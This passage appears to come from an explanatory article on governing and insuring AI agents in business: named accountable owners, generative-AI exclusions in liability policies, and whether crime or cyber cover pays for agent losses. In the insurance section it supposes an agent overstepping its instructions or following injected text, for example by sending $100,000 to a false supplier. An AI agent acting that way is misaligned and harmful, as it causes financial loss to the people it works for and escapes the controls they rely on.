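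Nandakumara says that the UK regime and APRA, Australia's financial regulator, both expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. Both regimes assign responsibility mainly by area of business, so the executive in charge of payments would naturally answer for a payments agent. Companies outside finance can do the same without waiting for a law. Nandakumara thinks an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in production, a rule that would also cover forgotten, dormant agents.

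### Insurance

Insurance can cover part of the remaining loss, but existing policies may not apply. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mostly cover injury and property damage. A wrong payment or a leaked customer list is more likely to fall under a crime, cyber or professional policy, each with its own conditions.

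Whether an insurance policy pays may depend on what caused the loss. A crime policy might cover theft by someone who deceives an employee but leave it unclear whether deceiving an agent counts. A cyber policy that requires an intrusion might not cover losses from an agent that mistakenly changes records. Before approving deployment, the manager could describe one specific loss to the insurer, such as $100,000 sent to a false supplier. The insurer should say in writing whether it would pay if the agent made a mistake, overstepped its instructions or followed injected text.

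Some insurers are designing cover for agents. PYMNTS reports that AIUC, a start-up, raised $15 million from investors to insure losses from agents' failures, including wrong transactions and compliance breaches. That funding gives little idea of how large a claim the company could pay. AIUC requires customers to document their controls before it covers them, so a company that can't produce the evidence for the gate may not be able to buy this insurance either.
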